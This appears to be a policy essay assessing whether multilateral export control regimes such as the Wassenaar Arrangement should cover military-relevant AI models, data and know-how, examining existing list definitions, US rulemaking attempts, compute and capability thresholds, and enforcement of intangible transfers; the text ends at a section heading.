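# Should multilateral export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement cover military-relevant AI software and know-how?

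## What the Wassenaar lists already cover, and where AI falls outside them

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which weapons, and which civilian goods with military uses, should require a government licence to export. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996. In his *General Debate Statement* to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, György Molnár (2026), who heads the Arrangement's secretariat in Vienna, says it aims to make states more open and responsible about arms transfers and so prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and nearly all European Union countries, but not China.

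Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance footage, identify people and suggest targets, and much of the underlying software comes from civilian companies. Wassenaar's lists already cover some AI software built for weapons. They have no entry for AI models as such. Should they have one? The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The present lists leave a gap, so that militarily important AI can cross borders without a licence.
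2. Officials can write an entry that picks out this AI and leaves ordinary software alone.
3. States can enforce the entry, on computer files and on know-how, at a cost to open research that they are willing to bear.
4. Enough of the states that supply the technology would agree to it.

The case depends on all four, and the following sections test each in turn. Whether there is a gap depends on the wording of the existing lists, which can be read more broadly than the absence of the word "AI" might suggest.

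### How the Arrangement works

Wassenaar has two lists. The munitions list has 22 categories of items for military use. The dual-use list, for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, has nine categories that run from special materials through computers and sensors to aerospace. Most entries define items by a technical description, often with a number in it. Detonating cord, for instance, is on the dual-use list if its explosive core exceeds 64 grams per metre, which an exporter can measure.

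The members decide by consensus at a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually each December, so a single state can stop a new entry, as Russia has reportedly done with some emerging technologies. A WTO publication describes the decisions as "politically binding", meaning that the lists bind exporters only after each government writes them into its own law. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025), for example, marks in its margins the items that come from Wassenaar's lists of especially sensitive goods. National officials grant or refuse export licences, and members report certain transfers and refusals to one another.

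The Wassenaar Arrangement has no power to inspect its members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both of which can send inspectors into member states. Wassenaar can only coordinate policy and share good practice. It also doesn't tell companies how to apply an entry, and its *Control Lists* page refers questions about implementation to national contacts. Two members can therefore interpret the same entry differently. The lists also matter outside the membership, since many other countries borrow from them and the Arrangement briefs 45 partner countries on its work.

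Three other groups coordinate export controls for weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and, for chemical and biological weapons, the Australia Group. At the June 2026 plenary of the Australia Group (2026), participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", but that wording does not commit them to any action. Wassenaar deals with conventional arms, and most military AI now in use falls into that category.

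### The tests that decide whether AI needs a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers military software in entry 21 (ML21), which has three parts. The broadest covers software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production, operation or maintenance of equipment on the list. Another names particular kinds of program, including simulations of military scenarios, command and intelligence software, and software for offensive cyber operations. The last covers software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment, which would seem to include a program that turned an ordinary camera drone into a guided weapon.

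These controls don't mention AI, but they already cover it in many weapons. A neural network trained to steer a missile is software specially designed for the missile, just as a hand-written guidance program would be.

Information has a separate entry, ML22. In export control, "technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. ML22 covers technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". General knowledge that happens to help is not covered. Information that meets this test stays controlled even if it also has a civilian use.

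A trained model does not fit clearly under either software or technology. It is largely a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. The lists define software as a collection of programs, which describes the code that runs a model better than it describes the weights. Technology includes technical data, which may consist of "models, formulae, tables", although the drafters presumably had engineering documents in mind. Kolja Brockmann, in a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that states may treat models, algorithms and training data as software or as technology, but that many governments are unclear how to do so.

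Several exemptions apply across these entries. Under the general notes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), software needs no licence if shops sell it from stock without restriction and buyers can install it without much help from the supplier. The notes also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which means anything released without restrictions on further dissemination, even if it is under copyright. There is a good case that a model whose weights anyone may download is exempt on this definition, which is a difficulty for the third premise. The notes also exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. ML22 repeats the exemptions for public-domain information and basic research.

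Since no list can name everything, states also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end user or intended use. Under the international standards, these controls apply to items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and to items for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. Wassenaar's members agreed on the embargo rule in 2003. It applies only if the destination is under a United Nations embargo, or a regional one that the exporting state follows, and the authorities have informed the exporter that the items may be for a military end use. The rule defines "military end use" as use together with something on the national munitions list.

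### An algorithm, a training set and a trained model

Brockmann applies these tests to the stages of building an AI system, starting with the learning algorithm, the general procedure a computer uses to find patterns in data. Developers use the same few families of algorithm for medical scans, translation and target recognition, so an algorithm is hardly ever "peculiarly responsible" for what a weapon can do. In most cases it fails the "required" test, even where the finished model needs a licence. Most of these algorithms are open source anyway.

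The training set is harder to classify. In Brockmann's view, raw data enables nothing in particular, but developers select, structure and label it, and each step makes its intended use a little clearer. A million street photographs could serve anyone, but a set containing only overhead images of armoured vehicles, labelled by type and by which side fields them, gives a good indication of its intended use. A licensing officer could reasonably ask whether a listed targeting system needs that set to reach its performance. Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set. Such data is much easier to tie to a listed product than data from a public archive.

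With a trained model, the officer can check whether it gives a listed item some function or level of performance that the item would otherwise lack. If it does, it may count as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. Models that developers intend for a wide range of uses and sell off the shelf are harder to classify, because some end up inside sensitive military systems without any feature that marks them out for that purpose. Brockmann does not think export controls can cover all transfers of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and ordinary trade.

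Whether the lists cover a model therefore depends more on its purpose than on its capability. They cover a small, crude classifier trained for one missile but not a far more capable general model. The regime treats other goods the same way, and this is defensible. Trucks can carry soldiers, for example, but nobody proposes to license every truck. But it means the lists take no account of general capability, however militarily useful it becomes.

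Brockmann suggests several changes, most of them modest, and none would add an entry for AI models in general. Governments could publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the "required" and "specially designed or modified" thresholds, so that exporters in different countries get similar answers. They could also state which end uses of AI should trigger controls, which might include fully autonomous weapons. Wassenaar or the EU could add entries for specific sensitive applications, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the related data and models easier to classify. States could also extend their military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

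The proposals stem from a complaint about missing norms. Treaties require a licensing officer to refuse an export that would help someone build a nerve agent. For conventional weapons, the officer can apply the Arms Trade Treaty and the laws of war, but states have never agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to call for special restraint. A new list entry would give officers more exports to review without settling which ones to refuse.

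### Facial recognition, sold three ways

A single technology can have both civilian and military uses. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta examined the case of facial recognition in *The Militarization of Technology*, a SIPRI paper of November 2025. Their paper and Brockmann's both belong to a project led by the campaign group Privacy International, which helps explain the choice of example. Facial recognition unlocks phones and confirms identities for online banking. Ukraine's armed forces have also used software from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers, and in 2023 RealNetworks reportedly signed a contract to adapt its SAFR software for a small American military drone.

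If a company develops a facial recognition system specifically for use inside a type of equipment on the munitions list, exporting it would potentially need a licence under the existing controls on software or technology. If the company instead sells its standard product to a bank, a stadium or a defence ministry, the sale needs no licence under the lists, because Wassenaar has no entry for facial recognition. But if the same product goes to the army of a state under an arms embargo, for a military end use, the catch-all control should apply.

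The SAFR contract shows how fine the distinctions get. The lists cover specially "modified" software as well as software designed from scratch. If the drone counts as listed equipment, the adapted version would probably need an export licence, while the commercial version it came from would not. A buyer with competent engineers could import the commercial version and adapt it at home.

Wassenaar's own criteria make it hard to list facial recognition outright. Under the guidelines for the dual-use list, "general commercially applied materials or components should not be included", and Bromley and Maletta expect the technology's wide civilian use to be a barrier to any new entry. The criterion is sensible, since requiring a licence for something in every phone would overwhelm officials and stop very little. But it is hardest to meet for technologies that armies adopt from civilian industry,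 which is where most military AI now comes from.

The United States and the EU have each tried to go further on their own. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed controls on facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", along with related software and technology. It took comments until that September, and fourteen months later Bromley and Maletta found no evidence that it had adopted the rule. When the EU rewrote its dual-use regulation, the European Commission wanted to include the word "biometrics" in the definition of surveillance items. Companies and member states worried about the effect on European business, and the final text of 2021 left the word out. The regulation's catch-all for unlisted surveillance items covers only those designed for covert surveillance, so it does not apply to facial recognition that works from ordinary,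 visible security cameras.

Both attempts concerned police repression and human rights more than military power, so they are imperfect evidence of how an entry for military AI would fare. The American proposal is still discouraging. Its drafters had limited it to one application and one design purpose, much as Brockmann recommends, but it did not get through even one government, and a Wassenaar entry would need the agreement of forty-two.

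### How large is the gap?

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Flynn (2020) makes a respectable case that there is hardly any gap in coverage. He distinguishes general-purpose AI software, chiefly the free libraries that programmers use to build AI systems, from the application-specific software they build with it. Flynn thinks controls on general-purpose software would fail, because its owners want everyone to have it, and would harm American research. He considers application-specific software, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data proper targets, but holds that existing controls already cover them through the "specially designed" wording.

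Flynn's argument holds for software built for a weapon, and SIPRI's researchers reach much the same conclusion. But he argues from American lists, which are longer than Wassenaar's. His example of surveillance and censorship software depends on a category of crime-control items that the United States has kept on its own list since the 1970s and that the multilateral regimes do not share. His assumption that each tool "can only serve a single, narrow purpose" is a more serious problem. It was a fair description of most AI systems in early 2020, but a large language model has already been trained, at great expense, and can be used for thousands of tasks, some of them military.

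A later CSET article on such models relied on catch-all controls. American law forbids exporting any American item without a licence if the exporter knows that it will help to make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that it will, and deliberately avoiding finding out is no defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, can also intervene before an export. If a foreign firm planned to pass an American AI model to a company that might use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the firm that it needed a licence and then refuse to grant one.

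These powers are strong, and a model that is on no list can still be controlled under them. But they don't apply when the exporter has no relevant knowledge and BIS has sent no warning, which must be the usual situation for a company that sells access to a general model to very many customers. The end uses they cover are also mostly weapons of mass destruction and missiles. For conventional arms, the common Wassenaar standard covers only embargoed destinations. Neither the lists nor the common catch-all therefore covers a general model supplied to an arms manufacturer in a country under no embargo for work on drones or targeting.

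Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also see a gap in the controls, but a different one. They think the policy debate has neglected AI used for intelligence, surveillance and targeting in favour of hypothetical chemical and biological weapons. They argue that an AI system contains no hardware or software distinctive enough to control without also restricting ordinary computing. The system is distinctive because of what it has learned, so they think controls should focus on training data. They propose explicit restrictions on data for AI systems that support surveillance, command and similar military functions, but acknowledge that the US munitions list may already cover some of this data.

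This fits Brockmann's observation that a labelled data set reveals its purpose more readily than an algorithm does, but it would be hard to turn into a Wassenaar entry. The data that most worries Khlaaf and colleagues is personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from brokers and use to train commercial models. Nobody gathered it for a weapon, and it is hard to see how it could be "peculiarly responsible" for the performance of any listed item. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves call the problem of applying such restrictions to commercial models "likely existential". A data control would work best on battlefield imagery that an arms company has labelled for its own product, which ML22 probably covers already.

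Their paper reports that commercial laboratories are working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data, which means training them further for a particular job. The fine-tuned version is a good candidate for "specially modified" software, but the general model underneath it is not. If a foreign army imports a general model and fine-tunes it itself, the step that would have made the model a controlled item happens after the export, so no listed item crosses a border.

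The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. On a fair reading, the lists already cover purpose-built military AI, but governments need guidance to interpret them consistently. The gap is in exports of capable general models, and of commercial products such as facial recognition, to conventional military users in states that are not under embargo. A new entry for AI would add little unless it covered these items, but under Wassenaar's criterion on commercial goods, members are supposed to leave them uncontrolled.

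The members have shown little sign of wanting to add AI models to the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer think have military significance. The updated entries are only examples, so the statement could have omitted a small change to a software entry. But it is unlikely to have omitted a first entry for AI models, and it doesn't mention AI.

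## Whether a control list entry can pick out military-relevant AI

To fill this gap, an entry would have to describe AI that was not designed for weapons, precisely enough for an exporter to tell whether a product is on the list. Since 2018, American officials have tried naming whole fields of research, then describing one kind of software by what it does, and later counting the computation used to train a model. None of these efforts appears to have produced a control that is still in force, though weak definitions are only part of the reason.

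### Naming whole fields

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 requires the president to run an ongoing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Officials must consider what other countries are developing, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would slow the technology's spread abroad. The Commerce Department must then control the technologies they identify, with some exceptions, and must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo.

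Under the same section, the Secretary of State "shall propose" that Wassenaar or another regime add each identified technology to its list, so any AI control drafted under the act also becomes a proposal to other governments. If the regime has not added the technology within three years, the head of the responsible agency may decide whether national security still warrants a US-only control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (November 2018) listed 14 categories of technology. One was artificial intelligence, with eleven sub-areas that included neural networks, computer vision, language processing and planning. Some of the examples were ordinary, such as machine translation, scheduling and game playing. BIS called the categories "representative" and asked the public which specific technologies within them mattered to national security.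 It did not propose to license everything in them, and it left out "fundamental research", which broadly means research that scientists are free to publish.

BIS received more than 200 responses, according to *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019). Many respondents objected that the technologies were not emerging. The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), a comment on behalf of companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook, described many of the AI sub-areas as already in "widespread global commercial use". The digital rights group CDT (2019) noted that for almost 40 years organisations had used expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and that language processing went back to the 1950s. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, expected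 the vast majority of AI uses to be civilian.

These companies had sales to protect, and a field's age proves little, since an old field can still produce a new military tool. But their objection does give a good reason not to list whole fields, because "computer vision" covers both missile seekers and supermarket checkouts.

Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, argued in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that nobody could practicably list all the algorithms, models, weights and datasets that make up AI. If officials used the vague word "AI" instead, he warned, careful researchers would share less than the law allowed, while "the brazen will exploit the ambiguity". He recommended controlling the machines that make advanced chips, partly because they are easy to define and track.

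Several of the critics still supported narrow controls. IBM told BIS that it had advocated controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, and wanted them to focus on specific, non-commercial applications. Matheny accepted controls on products designed for police and intelligence agencies, on biometric tools for mass surveillance, and on exports of censorship components to particular users.

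The Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), a joint submission from five associations representing all the major American research universities and medical schools, proposed a definition of emerging technology. The technology must be "required" for developing a specific and identifiable weapon or intelligence application. It must also give the United States an identifiable military or intelligence advantage, be neither available nor under development abroad, and fall outside existing multilateral controls. The associations said they would accept a control if experts from government, industry and universities agreed that it met the act's standards.

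This test is clear, but it would leave most military-relevant AI uncontrolled. The word "required" also limits Wassenaar's controls on military technology, and a general model is rarely required for one particular weapon. Most AI techniques are also known abroad. The associations also asked BIS never to define an item as "capable for use with" something sensitive, because that wording catches ordinary goods. They were right, but the wording is also the most direct way to cover a general model, whose military significance lies in what a buyer could do with it.

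### Describing what the software does

BIS took a much narrower approach in January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created an entry, numbered 0D521, for software that helps people find objects in pictures of the earth's surface. Armies use such software to look for vehicles, and mapping companies use it to look for buildings. The entry covers geospatial software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network well suited to images. The software must also do four things:

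1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect examples of the object sought and examples of other things.
2. It adjusts the examples of the object to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on both sets of examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the examples with that of objects in the picture.

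Software must meet all four criteria to fall under the entry. A code library that engineers run by typing commands has no graphical interface, so it fails the first criterion. Many developers train the network on rotated and recoloured copies of their examples, so that it learns to ignore those differences, instead of standardising the examples as the second criterion describes. A program that trains a network but leaves the searching to another program fails the fourth. The entry also excludes software for training transformers, the type of network behind large language models and many newer vision systems, even if those networks are good at finding tanks. The trained network, which is the part an army would use, also seems to fall outside the entry if a company exports it without the training software.

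Military purpose is not one of the criteria. A company whose program counts houses for insurers could need a licence, and a defence contractor could avoid one by leaving out the graphical interface. The entry did not single out worrying buyers either, since the licence requirement applied to every destination except Canada.

Still, an engineer with no knowledge of warfare could answer each question with a yes or a no. The university associations had asked for this technical precision, and Wassenaar writes its own lists the same way. The law firm Paul Hastings read the entry as a sign that BIS meant to control only small slivers of technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020). An entry can also be too broad, as when Wassenaar's 2013 definition of "intrusion software" alarmed the researchers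 who defend computers against hackers.

The United States proposed the geospatial entry at Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put it in a temporary category whose entries expire after a year, and could extend it, at most twice, only if the government had submitted a proposal to the relevant regime. According to BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the government submitted one in 2020, but the members did not convene that year because of the pandemic, so BIS extended the control. BIS extended it again a year later, explaining in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) that the members' limited meetings in 2021 "did not allow for sufficient discussion". The second extension ran to 6 January 2023, which gave American diplomats the 2022 round to try again.

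The control then seems to have lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of these temporary entries, still listed the geospatial software in June 2026, but with an expiry date of January 2023. The entry showed no amendment after January 2022, and a further extension would have required a special finding by a senior Commerce official and a notice in the Federal Register. The table also still lists an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016, so a listing there is weak evidence that a control is in force. Once an entry expires, the item remains subject to American export law but is no longer on the control list, so most exports need no licence.

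If Wassenaar had accepted the proposal, BIS would presumably have moved the software to a permanent entry. But the members negotiate in private, so it is unclear whether any objected to the definition or the proposal ran out of time. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Wassenaar would refuse an AI entry, but better evidence that a government can write one in the regime's usual style for a commercial product that the munitions list does not cover. The 2024 American proposal on facial recognition used a similar method.

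Such an entry is hard to keep useful. During the three years that passed without an agreed multilateral control, developers were adopting types of network that the definition did not mention. Members could drop the reference to convolutional networks and cover any software that finds vehicles in overhead images. A definition like that would last longer, but it would also cover far more civilian products.

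### Counting the computation used in training

No list of functions can describe a general model, because users keep finding new uses for it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations if their developers kept the weights private. It excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download.

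An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes in training. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training and check it against its records afterwards. This is an advantage for a control list because the exporter does not have to predict how the model might be used in a war.

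The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its military relevance. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a model that writes advertising, while an arms manufacturer could train an excellent target detector with a tiny fraction of that. Excluding open weights makes sense in American law, which does not control published information, but it means two equally capable models would be treated differently if only one had published weights.

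BIS never tested the threshold in practice. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced". The summary of the new rule does not name the weights entry, but BIS says it is rescinding the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule". The entry was one of those changes, so it has presumably been rescinded too. Because BIS withdrew the whole framework, the rescission does not show whether compute can define a controlled model.

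The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The exemption suggests that even in a rule on chips, the amount of computation was not enough to identify the threat, and officials had to consider what the computation was for.

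Any fixed threshold would also go out of date as developers found better training methods. Suppose these cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Wassenaar's members would have to lower the threshold at every annual plenary to keep covering the same ability. Each reduction would bring in more companies and more ordinary commercial models, which members should not control under the regime's own criteria.

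Drafters would also have to decide which training to count. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model can inherit much of the larger one's skill at low cost. An entry that counted only the small model's own training would fail to cover such a model. If the entry also counted the larger model's training, a company that had bought or downloaded the answers might have no way of knowing the total.

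Compute is a somewhat useful but indirect measure of capability. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable.

### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to measure capability directly. Wassenaar already defines much hardware by performance, and it could do the same with AI for a single task. For example, an entry might cover any model that finds armoured vehicles in overhead images above a set success rate. A detector's score depends on the test images, their resolution and the acceptable rate of false alarms, so the drafters would have to specify all three, which engineers know how to do.

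A general model's score is much less stable. It depends on how the tester words the task, what tools the model is allowed to use and how long it is allowed to work, so two honest laboratories could get different results from the same weights. A company that wanted to avoid a licence could also train its model to do badly on the test, and the buyer could restore the ability with a little more training.

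If the members published the test, its questions would end up in training data and the scores would lose their meaning, but exporters could not check their own products against a secret test. The Council on Governmental Relations and its partners warned in 2019 that a control would not work if exporters needed knowledge of military applications that the public does not generally have.

It is also unclear what a military test should contain. *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised the question of how to determine an emerging technology's military utility. A test of planning supplies for an armoured brigade would measure much the same skill as a test of planning disaster relief. In a proposal with OpenAI, Microsoft (2020) objected more generally that technologies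 meeting the same performance criteria can help develop medicines and fertilisers or weapons of mass destruction. The two companies also expected such criteria to go out of date quickly.

Officials could use compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide which ones need a licence. That would spare small developers the cost of testing. But officials would still have to lower the compute threshold regularly, and the capability test would still pick out powerful models regardless of who intended to use them.

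The second premise therefore holds for particular applications, if members are willing to keep rewriting the entries. It is much weaker for general models, which make up most of the gap. An entry can pick out the most capable general models, but whether a model is militarily relevant depends mainly on who has it and what they do with it.

Microsoft and OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in 2020 and preferred to restrict users and uses. They acknowledged that such rules depend on hard-to-obtain information about customers, and proposed building the checks into the technology itself. Software would verify the user's identity, "tagging" would extend the same controls to anything derived from a sensitive product, and secure hardware would block unauthorised code. These checks are most credible while the developer runs the model on its own computers. A foreign army with a copy of the weights and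 its own unrestricted hardware could run the model with software that omits the checks.

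## Whether code and know-how can be controlled without harming open research

A foreign army that wants its own copy of a model's weights has to get the file across a border. Requiring a licence for that transfer helps only if officials have some chance of noticing an unlicensed one and the rules don't also obstruct ordinary research.

### How software and knowledge cross borders

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of guns, but software can leave a country by email or download, and an engineer can pass on know-how in conversation. Export officials call these intangible transfers. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a SIPRI study of how European governments apply controls on these transfers, reports that Wassenaar's members agreed in 2001 that national law should cover listed software and technology "irrespective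 of the way in which the transfer takes place". The agreement has been hard to enforce.

Controlled files are hard to catch even when they are carried on a physical device. In *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, Bauer and Bromley (2019) consider a traveller with such files on a flash drive. Customs officers would have to pick out that traveller, read the drive and recognise that its contents need a licence, which is extremely unlikely without a tip-off or a specialist. To catch an email or a download, officials would have to intercept communications, and EU states differ widely in their legal powers and skills to do so. Bauer and Bromley knew of no EU country that had prosecuted anyone for breaking the rules on intangible transfers. It seems likelier that officials were missing violations than that exporters were unusually compliant.

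Countries have also disagreed about whether storing controlled data on a foreign cloud server is an export. In 2018 Germany treated moving such data to a server outside the EU as an export, while Britain went by the location of the person reading the data. A German company that copied listed software to a server in Singapore for its own staff at home would therefore have needed a licence, while a British company doing the same would not.

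Auditors have a better chance than customs officers of detecting violations because they can visit a company and go through its emails, server logs, help-desk reports and invoices. But few countries had auditors trained in export control law, and Dutch customs officials told SIPRI that they did not know how they would detect falsified records. In practice, enforcement depends on exporters' willingness to comply.

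The most capable AI models are somewhat easier to control, because only a few companies build them and the files are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, and a company that monitors its network should notice. The company also has a commercial reason to monitor, since the model's weights are its main product. Know-how is far easier to move, because a researcher can explain a training method in an afternoon and leave no record.

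Prosecutors do sometimes win such cases. In 2009 an American court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to 48 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Roth had worked on a US Air Force contract to develop plasma technology for the wings of military drones, and he passed restricted technical data to a Chinese citizen. Kidwell writes in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* that the recipient was a graduate student on Roth's research team. Roth also carried restricted documents to China, and once asked the student to email restricted material. King's College London's *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (2020) includes other academics, among them American and Canadian professors who exported chip technology to China.

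Roth's data came from a weapons contract, so prosecutors could use the law on military exports. A researcher who explains how to train a general-purpose model would be much harder to prosecute, because the same knowledge is used to build civilian products.

It is also uncertain how much a recipient gains from documents alone. Bromley and Maletta distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing the work. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb, but they still needed four years to explode their own. In the 1970s the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine bought the rights to assemble a Rolls-Royce jet engine and was offered training, but it largely failed to learn how to make one itself. Missing know-how slowed both programmes, though it did not stop the Soviet one.

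Model weights are unusually valuable to steal because the recipient can skip training, the step that required tacit knowledge. Someone who buys a blueprint must still learn to build the machine, but someone with a model's weights can run it with ordinary engineering skill and enough hardware. Controlling weights would therefore withhold more than controlling most technical documents does, while controlling training know-how would mainly slow a rival down.

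### A student, a laboratory and a file of source code

Suppose a company lends an American university the source code for a controlled infrared camera system and asks the laboratory to keep it confidential. A doctoral student there is a foreign citizen without permanent residence. If her supervisor lets her read the code, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to her country, even though the file never leaves the building. If sending the code to that country would need a licence, the supervisor needs one before showing it to her.

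If the company then posts the same code on a public website, where anyone may download and share it, the code counts as published and the supervisor can give it to the student without a licence. The student is the same and the code is just as dangerous, but requiring a licence would no longer keep the code from her.

American law also has a fundamental-research exclusion. It covers technology and software that result from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If the student writes her own image-processing program for a thesis she will publish, the program is not controlled. The company's confidential code remains controlled, because the exclusion covers the results of research, not restricted material used in it.

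For AI, much would depend on how officials classified model weights. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Showing weights to a foreign colleague would therefore be an export if BIS treated them as technology, but not if it treated them as something like object code.

The argument for applying these rules to AI researchers is that people carry know-how with them. Without a deemed-export rule, Roth could have lawfully taught his student in Knoxville what he could not lawfully email to Beijing. The rule also has little effect on university work that ends in publication, so it would mostly affect companies' secret methods, which are the ones most worth protecting.

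But those companies employ many foreign researchers, and AI teams share code constantly. A broad entry could require a licence before a foreign colleague joined a project or even read a message about it. Citizenship is also a poor predictor of how someone will use knowledge. Dutch courts have ruled that screening students by nationality is discriminatory unless an international legal obligation, such as United Nations sanctions on North Korea, requires it. Bromley and Maletta also found that very few scientists knew enough about export controls to apply them, and that even informed scientists struggled to interpret the exemption for basic research.

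European governments have tried methods that interfere less with daily work. Britain screens many foreign postgraduates once, before they arrive, if they plan to study subjects that could help a programme for weapons of mass destruction. France requires researchers of any nationality to have security clearance for certain protected laboratories. Either method would suit a laboratory doing military AI better than a licence for each exchange of knowledge, but neither would work well for AI in general, because most of computer science would count as sensitive.

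### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have fought with programmers over a similar control before. Until 1996 the United States kept most encryption software on its munitions list, since strong encryption could hide messages from its intelligence agencies. The rules were more lenient for printed matter than for files. In 1994 the State Department decided that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely but a floppy disk with the book's source code could not. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exploited this difference in 1997 by printing several thousand pages of its code, exporting the books legally and scanning them back into computers in Europe.

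Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the US government after it told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. A federal district court held in 1996 that the constitution protects source code as speech. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent for the whole country.

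Foreign competition mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Companies abroad were selling strong encryption, and American firms complained that the controls drove away customers and made computers less secure. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption after a technical review, and let programmers post their source code online if they notified officials.

Wassenaar never removed encryption from its list, which still covers products that use common ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits. That includes almost all modern encryption, but the list exempts software in the public domain and most products sold to the general public. Bromley and Maletta note that many programs for banking and computer security still need licences. They also explain that European governments like the entry because it lets them see exports they would otherwise miss. Before Wassenaar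 listed spyware, officials could control some of it because it contained encryption.

AI weights, like encryption software, have wide civilian use and are easy to copy, but they are much harder to recreate. A competent programmer could write a strong cipher from a published paper on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes a very large data centre. Cryptographers also need to publish their methods so that others can look for weaknesses, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model can sell access for years without sharing the weights. Controls on closed weights therefore have a better chance of working than controls on encryption did, at least until a foreign developer trains an equally good model.

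Bernstein's argument that source code is speech also fits weights less well, because nobody can learn ideas from reading a trillion numbers the way programmers do from reading source code. A court might still protect the person who publishes weights. The argument is much stronger for the code and papers that describe how to train a model, so know-how would be harder to restrict than weights in the United States.

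### The trouble with "intrusion software"

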